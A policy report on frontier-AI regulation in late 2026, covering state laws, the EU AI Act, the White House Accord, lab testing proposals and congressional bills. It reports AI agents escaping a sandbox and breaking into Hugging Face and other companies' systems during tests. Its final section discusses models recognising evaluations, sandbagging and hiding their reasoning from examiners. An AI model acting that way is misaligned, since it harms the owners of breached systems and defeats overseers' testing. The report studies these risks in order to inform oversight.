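They also agreed that AGI in a strong sense, able to do virtually everything a person can, would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team now thinks AI may well match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Kapoor and colleagues had recommended their policies whichever timeline proved right, so this change gives the team no reason to drop them and, if anything, makes them more urgent.

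Several of these measures, and some that Winter and Bullock or Kapoor and Narayanan propose separately, would be useful whether AGI is close or far away:

| Measure | If AGI is two years away | If AGI is twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosures and incident reports | Officials may see a danger in time to act | Legislators can aim later rules at problems that have actually occurred |
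| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal a secret acceleration | Staff can report ordinary hazards |
| Government experts who can test models | They can check urgent claims from the labs | They can advise on AI that hospitals and public agencies use |
| Better security for power grids, schools and hospitals | They can better resist attacks using AI | They can better resist ordinary hackers |
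| Screening of synthetic biology orders | It is harder to turn an AI's advice into a weapon | It is harder to make one without AI, too |
| Protection of model weights from theft | A lab can still hold back a dangerous model | Companies keep valuable trade secrets |

People can support this list for opposite reasons. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because the two are wrong about AI, since if it is an exceptional technology, it is especially important not to slow down the defenders.

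Narayanan and Kapoor want more open-weight models, because competition and wide access would help defenders and stop a few companies from gaining too much power. They admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. But they think a government that restricted open models to guard against superintelligence would make the ordinary risks worse. A compromise could leave the government poorly protected against both, so it will eventually have to decide which danger it takes more seriously.

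The measures on the list may also be too weak if AGI comes soon. Disclosure does not stop a company from training a dangerous model, and defending hospitals would do little against a superintelligence that nobody can control. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

Even the agreed measures need someone to pass and fund them. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research. They suggest that resilience is hard for Washington because Congress must fund it and many agencies must work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. If governments keep putting off the ordinary work, Kapoor and Narayanan expect emergency restrictions that cost more and protect people less.

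## Which rules bind the labs now, and how long did they take?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Congress has not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it. A frontier lab's legal duties therefore come mainly from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. By December 2026, only the California and EU laws had taken effect. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

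### What a lab has to do

California's SB 53 applies to models that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and Illinois both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few routes to such harm, including expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

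The companies write these plans themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which the state relies on the companies' expertise but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little. He told Fortune (2026) that a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", as long as it is honest about the plan and sticks to it. Even so, companies are now legally required to follow their published plans, which were only promises before 2026.

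SB 53 also covers internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work before or without releasing it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to the governor's emergency office (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). If AI is speeding up AI research, a model could do much of the work on its successor between two summaries.

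New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's pattern but give companies less time to report incidents. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which legislators in the other two states tried and failed to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York dropped outside evaluation after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. Those audits would not have started until 2030, to give enough AI auditors time to enter the business, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

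The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add smaller models. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state's, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

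| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report on each new frontier model; summarize risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan; assess and reduce catastrophic risks | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
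| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report on each new frontier model; pay for a yearly independent audit; protect whistleblowers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep models secure | Depends on severity | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

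The state fines are tiny for a frontier lab. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that revenue would be about $2 billion.

The state laws may also not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them. KPMG (2026) notes that the three laws could instead become a national standard in practice because Congress has not written one.

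### The first cases

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of how well they could hack. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, and the public learned of the break-in because both companies chose to disclose it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting rule covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. At a hearing in August, an official from the emergency office confirmed that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

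The law was meant to give legislators evidence, so missing this incident was a serious failure. Exempting tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior to study it, and a duty to report every instance would flood the state with paperwork and might discourage testing. But that reason no longer applies once a model has broken into somebody else's computers. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

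It is hard to tell how well companies are obeying the parts of SB 53 that do apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of two violations. The first complaint, made in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. The second concerned the Astra models released in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so.

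California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Because SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the break-in, any case over the incident may have to rely on another part of SB 53 or on a different law.

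In the EU, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their escaped agents, but the office thought these were not enough. It has been asking developers of the most advanced models about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

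On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has said publicly only that it requested information and is assessing the replies.

The companies' best defense is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could reply that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from development as well as from sale and use. It might then treat the escapes as evidence of a poor risk assessment, without claiming any power over the tests. The answer will also affect other companies, such as Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems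 of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers such incidents, the EU's rules will miss much of the danger from internal deployment, and a lab that automates AI research could do most of that research before releasing anything.

### From proposal to enforcement

The table's last column shows when a law proposed in December 2026 would become enforceable if it took as long as the law in that row.

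| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | First enforcement powers | Months from proposal to enforcement | Same pace from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 | December 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 | October 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027; safety plans and audits January 2028 | January 2027 | Up to 24; up to 36 for audits | By December 2028; by December 2029 for audits |
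| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 64 | April 2032 |

The lab leaders forecast AGI in one to five years, or 12 to 60 months. A law as slow as the EU's would take effect after all of their dates. One as fast as California's would take effect in December 2027, before the 2028 to 2029 window that Hassabis gave in October but in the middle of the one Amodei gave in June. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher also in 2027.

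The table makes the EU look a little slower than it was. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered uses of AI from hiring to policing, and legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules took about three years, counting from 2023.

California took longer, 23 months, if the count starts with SB 1047, a stronger bill that state senator Scott Wiener proposed in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned an expert report. In April 2025, Wiener's SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The expert report came out in June, and that summer Wiener drew on its recommendations to add safety plans and incident reports to the bill. Newsom signed it at the end of September. A legislature can therefore pass a frontier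 AI law in about three months if somebody has already worked out what it should require.

SB 53's lighter requirements also helped it become law. It does not require the annual outside audits or the ability to shut a model down that SB 1047 would have required. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

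Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years. Audits might well have exposed weak controls at OpenAI earlier, but they would not necessarily have found the previously unknown software flaw that let the agents out. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal.

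For each of the four laws, between a third and three-fifths of the total time came after adoption. New York's legislature took three months to approve the RAISE Act, the governor took another six to sign it, and 13 more passed before it took effect. The EU spent 38 months on legislation, then waited 14 months for the first duties and another 12 for the power to enforce them. Illinois's audits will start 18 months after the governor signed the bill.

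Legislators choose these waiting times, so they could shorten them. Some of the delay is useful, since companies need time to write their plans and audit firms need time to hire people who understand frontier models. In Illinois, lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill in response to Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others, the Daily Herald reports. But a government that believes AGI may be two years away should not wait a year to require something as simple as incident reporting. It could require reporting immediately and audits later.

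### Controls without a procedure

The federal government moved much faster by improvising. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to a restricted group because of the cybersecurity risk. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed on June 2 was much weaker, setting up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models.

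Ten days later, according to CSIS, the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's strongest models. Because Anthropic has foreign customers and researchers, the order effectively froze both models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. No federal statute requires developers to get approval for a release, but they have good reason to cooperate with officials who can use export controls against them.

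Officials can issue export rules quickly because Congress, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempted them from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments, and limited ordinary court review. US export rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so they can apply within an office in San Francisco. But these rules were designed for goods, software and technical data, and it is much less clear that a company exports anything when a foreigner queries a model that stays on an American server.

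The order came about two months after Mythos's release, while every law in the table took at least a year. The freeze was also temporary, since Anthropic put a newer Fable model on general release in November. But the companies had to negotiate with no public standard for when a model is safe enough, no deadline for the government's decision and no clear route of appeal. In September a coalition was still asking President Trump to publish the voluntary framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

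An EU regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how the European Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts, and opens and closes a case. Companies can see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rules slow officials somewhat, but they let a company find out what it has to fix.

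Published criteria also help outsiders judge whether a government is acting fairly. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when the export order arrived. The government may have had a sound security reason for freezing the company's models, but without published criteria, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was retaliating, or check whether a rival's equally capable model would get the same treatment.

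### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The Accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies already train and sell. It calls for four layers of control and audit:

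1. The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that it does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

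The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the text mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

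Supporters can fairly call the Accord a fast first step. The signing came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Accord covers training as well as released products, and its clause on hacking addresses the behavior that SB 53's reporting rule missed. It calls for outside audits 15 months before Illinois will require them, and it applies to companies with very different attitudes to safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei, who wants much stricter rules, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

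*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though nothing more were needed. If Congress agrees with him, the Accord could delay the laws that would make it binding.

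On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report weakens the case for trusting the companies to police themselves. The second and fourth layers should make such warnings harder to ignore, because the warnings would reach a board committee. But executives who want to avoid bad news can hire a lenient auditor, and under the Accord the public might never find out.

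Any signatory that wants to show it is serious could copy the four layers into the safety plan it publishes under SB 53. California's attorney general could then sue it for failing to follow them.

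## Who should test a model, and who may stop its release?

The White House Accord lets a company release a model whatever its outside evaluator finds. In the summer of 2026, a few months before the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each published a stricter plan. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagreed about who should do the testing and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release.

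### What the companies proposed

Amodei modeled his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. He argued that frontier models, like airplanes, can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He therefore wanted the government to be able to block a model that fails its safety tests, or withdraw one already on sale.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four risks:

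- help with biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up or worsen any of those dangers.

Each developer would have to publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

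A government agency could act if a company skipped a required report or evaluation, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

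Anthropic also suggested limits to prevent political abuse. The agency could act only on one of those four findings, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and could not favor or punish a company for unrelated reasons. Developers could challenge its decisions in fast-tracked court cases. Legislators could go further and require the agency to sue for every penalty. For imminent dangers, it could still issue temporary orders, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

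These limits would make it harder for the agency to punish a company for its politics, but they could also stop it from acting on a danger that government experts had spotted and the evaluator had missed. To act, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes Amodei's plan as an agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Anthropic's framework instead presents the blocking power as a set of options, and says legislators could begin with something lighter. It also doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation before each launch, so a new model might reach the public between reviews.

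OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government test models but leave the release decision to the developer. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had skipped a recognized evaluation, which would give labs a commercial reason to cooperate. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal deployment and progress toward recursive self-improvement.

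The Google DeepMind plan is Hassabis's personal proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

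| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators; perhaps a government agency later | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | An industry-funded body under federal supervision |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards |
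| Who could block a release | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Only the developer | Only the developer at first; later the standards body |
| State laws | Override narrowly, and only if the federal law is strong | Override on frontier safety | No position |

OpenAI wants a single national system, so it argues that states should not run highly technical reviews or make national security decisions for the whole country (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). This is a fair point about testing, since states have no access to classified information on weapons, but it is a weaker argument against state rules on incident reports or whistleblowers, which don't require that access.

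In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan of the same name, Khan (2026) warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors that would replace them could take years to develop. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, companies would be subject to neither system in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were running.

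The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn was narrower than its June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 covers. The June framework required only a "significant" risk. The bill also dropped automated research from the dangers that could justify a block.

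### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill seven weeks after releasing the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version,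 which the sponsors have since revised, would still have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts heavier duties on bigger developers:

| Developer | Spending and revenue over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount, if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
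| Large | At least $1 billion spent on AI development and more than $50 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | At least $10 billion spent on AI development and more than $5 billion in revenue | Hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power to restrict a model, though a lab would not need permission to release one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary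 would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Disobeying could cost $10 million per violation per day. That is about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so it is a much more serious threat than the fines in state law.

The July text has two weaknesses. It lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could escape the rules. It also sets no firm standard for judging safeguards, requiring only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might think faster medical research justifies a small chance of disaster, and another might not. Transformer reports that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had told Senate leaders that the minimum they would accept was such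 standards, set by the government and not the companies.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In his news release (Targeted News Service), he called it "commonsense" oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. According to Transformer, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement matters most when the evidence is unclear, because an official who can't decide whether a model is safe would keep it off the market under an approval system but could not stop it under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress should not repeat its failure on social media, where it let the companies regulate themselves.

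The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline in November and are still taking advice on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Transformer reports that it would also make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to third parties, place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

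Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028, just after the period in which Amodei and Altman told the G7 to expect their milestones. If Congress took until the end of 2027, they would begin in mid-2029. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write rules, but the emergency power could start much sooner because it needs a small team and a clear procedure more than a finished set of tests.

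Other members of Congress have supported controls on release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test powerful models before they go on sale. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws. Republicans and Democrats therefore agree more about whether Washington should be able to stop a model than about what the states should give up in return.

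### A government agency or licensed private examiners?

Amodei's essay leaves open whether a government agency or private organizations should do the testing. He calls the private version "regulatory markets". Under it, the government decides what examiners must achieve, licenses private organizations that show they can do it, and lets them compete for business.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, an organization applying for a license as a verifier would explain its tests, how it would keep them up to date and how it would make developers fix problems. The government would check that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. Each very large developer would then choose a verifier and give it access to the company's records. According to FAI, a think tank, the verifier would report every six months to the company and the government at the same time.

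A verifier could lose its license if models it had checked turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record the problems they find in writing. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results could keep up.

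Competition among verifiers works badly if developers choose their own, because the easiest way to win a customer may be to ask fewer questions. A verifier that lost one of five big labs as a client would also struggle to replace it. The threat of losing a license is meant to deter leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could work for years before anything went wrong. The damage by then might be enormous.

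Khan doubts that the US needs a private market at all. The government relies on private assessors to check the cloud computing services its agencies buy because there are too many for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government examiners could probably start sooner, would not depend on the labs for fees and could work more easily with classified information. Khan accepts that a mixed system might make sense as the number of models grows.

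ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would have the government gradually hand testing over to private examiners if a healthy market for them develops, but always keep the power to act when they fail. Starting with government testing is safer because officials who had tested models themselves could better judge private examiners. If Congress prefers to start with private examiners, Anthropic's framework offers two useful protections: a common fund to pay them, and random assignment of highly rated examiners in the most serious cases.

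### One model at the gate

Suppose a lab has finished a model and wants to release it under OpenAI's plan. OpenAI would let Congress set the deadline, so assume CAISI has 30 days.

1. CAISI checks whether the model is capable enough, or different enough from the last version, to need an evaluation.
2. The lab provides the model together with the safeguards it plans to use.
3. CAISI's staff test what the model can do and whether the safeguards work. Security agencies supply experts and classified information about weapons and hacking.
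4. CAISI sends the lab its findings and recommends changes.
5. The lab decides whether to make them, publishes the findings with its response, and releases the model or holds it back.

If CAISI found on day 25 that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the lab could still release it on day 30. The lab would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Most companies would probably hold the model back, but Khan points out that disclosure does not prevent a release and that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

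CAISI might also fail to finish. Under OpenAI's plan, the lab could then release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI has enough experts to test one model at a time, each test takes 30 days, and three labs submit models on the same day. What happens to them depends on the rule for a missed deadline:

| If CAISI misses the deadline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab may release the model (OpenAI's plan) | Day 30, tested | Day 30, untested | Day 30, untested |
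| CAISI gets one 30-day extension | Day 30, tested | Day 60, tested | Day 60, untested |
| The lab must wait for the results | Day 30, tested | Day 60, tested | Day 90, tested |

OpenAI's rule gives the public the least protection when the examiners are busiest. A lab with something to hide could submit its model when it knew several other models were about to arrive. Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough money to meet its deadlines or allowing a time-limited extension.

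Making labs wait until testing is finished would also create problems. Model C's developer would lose two months to a competitor through no fault of its own, and an administration that disliked the company could punish it by working slowly. An extension with a fixed limit is the best of the three rules, provided that CAISI has to give a written reason for using it and tests the riskiest models first. Model C would still be released untested, so the extension can't make up for having too few examiners.

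### Letting vetted users in first

Regulators have an option between full public release and no release. It is called staged access, and it means a company first gives the model to users it has checked. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way, then opened it to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

Staged access makes most sense for cybersecurity. If banks, power companies and software makers get a strong hacking model before criminals do, they can use it to find and repair their weaknesses. Lehane gives this as a reason for consistent federal testing, since an unpredictable process could keep useful tools from defenders. But a regional hospital or water company may have nobody who can use the model or install the repairs. In its framework, Anthropic therefore asks governments to pay for engineers and shared security services for these organizations.

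Early access gives defenders only limited time. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months open models might have the hacking abilities that were causing alarm at the time, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones. Early access also helps less against biological threats. Amodei notes that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders, and protecting a population from a new disease is much harder than updating its software.

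A place on the list of vetted organizations is valuable, so whoever draws up the list can use it to do favors. The government should publish the criteria and let rejected organizations appeal. With those protections, staged access could also make the deadline less of a problem. If CAISI hadn't finished testing Model C by day 30, the developer could release it to vetted hospitals and security firms while the tests continued.

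### Can the examiners be competent and fair?

Testing a frontier model takes people who understand one, and most of them work for the labs. Khan estimates that the House proposal implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, an amount Anthropic takes in about every 13 hours. She thinks computing power would be a smaller problem than pay, because testing a model costs far less than training it. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to hire quickly, as the government did for its semiconductor program, but faster hiring would not close the salary gap with the labs.

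Hiring from the labs also creates conflicts of interest, because an examiner who hopes to return to a lab might not want to annoy it. Waiting periods before examiners can go back and bans on handling cases that involve former employers would help, but both would make the jobs less attractive. Hassabis's plan could pay higher salaries because the industry would fund it, but the examiners would then depend on the companies they test for their budget. A levy set by law would be safer than contributions that a lab could threaten to withdraw.

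Favoritism is already possible without a formal approval process. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure, which includes time limits and hearings. That would discourage improvised orders, although officials could still claim to be acting for another reason. Another worry is that the commerce secretary, a political appointee, could order a model off the market and would also choose the official who licenses the verifiers.

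### Smaller and open-weight developers

Most of these plans exempt small companies. Hassabis would leave out any model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Khan objects that a growing company would suddenly face the costs of audits and tests when it reaches the frontier. She calls these requirements a "tollbooth." Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act help, because a company that has just trained its first large model would begin with reports and only later need an audit or a verifier. The government could also pay for a new entrant's first evaluation.

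Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The developer often can't see how people use the downloaded copies either, so it may never learn of an incident that it would have to report. A test before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it may be the last chance to act. The examiner is also more likely to refuse the release of an open-weight model, since it has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

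If the US government refused to allow a model's release, a foreign developer could still publish its weights abroad. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from every country, which could keep a dangerous model out of American companies' products, but a criminal could still download it. American developers could reasonably complain that the law restricted them more than criminals. The best reply is that some dangerous models will come first from American labs, and delaying their release still gives defenders time. That reply gets weaker as foreign open models catch up.

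### When a model recognizes the test

An examiner needs to know both what a model can do and what it will do when nobody is checking. A model that realizes it is being tested might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

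Tests can still be useful when a model suspects it is being tested. If the model breaks into a test network, the examiner learns that it can. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to deceive its testers may be honest or may have detected the test and behaved accordingly. Tests are therefore better at finding dangerous abilities than at showing that a model is trustworthy, and the argument for requiring models to pass them before release is stronger for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for loss of control.

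Hassabis wants the standards body to write secret tests, so that labs can't train for them, and to replace old tests perhaps every three months. He also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, which might reveal when a model is treating a question as a test. But a model can learn to hide its reasoning as well as its abilities. Examiners should also test whether the lab's safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to get around them, because the result depends less on the model's honesty.

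A test just before release also comes too late to prevent harm that starts inside the lab, such as the Hugging Face break-in that an internal test led to. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover a model's development and internal use, but the commerce secretary could invoke it only after learning of the danger.

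## Who outside the company can see what happens before a release?

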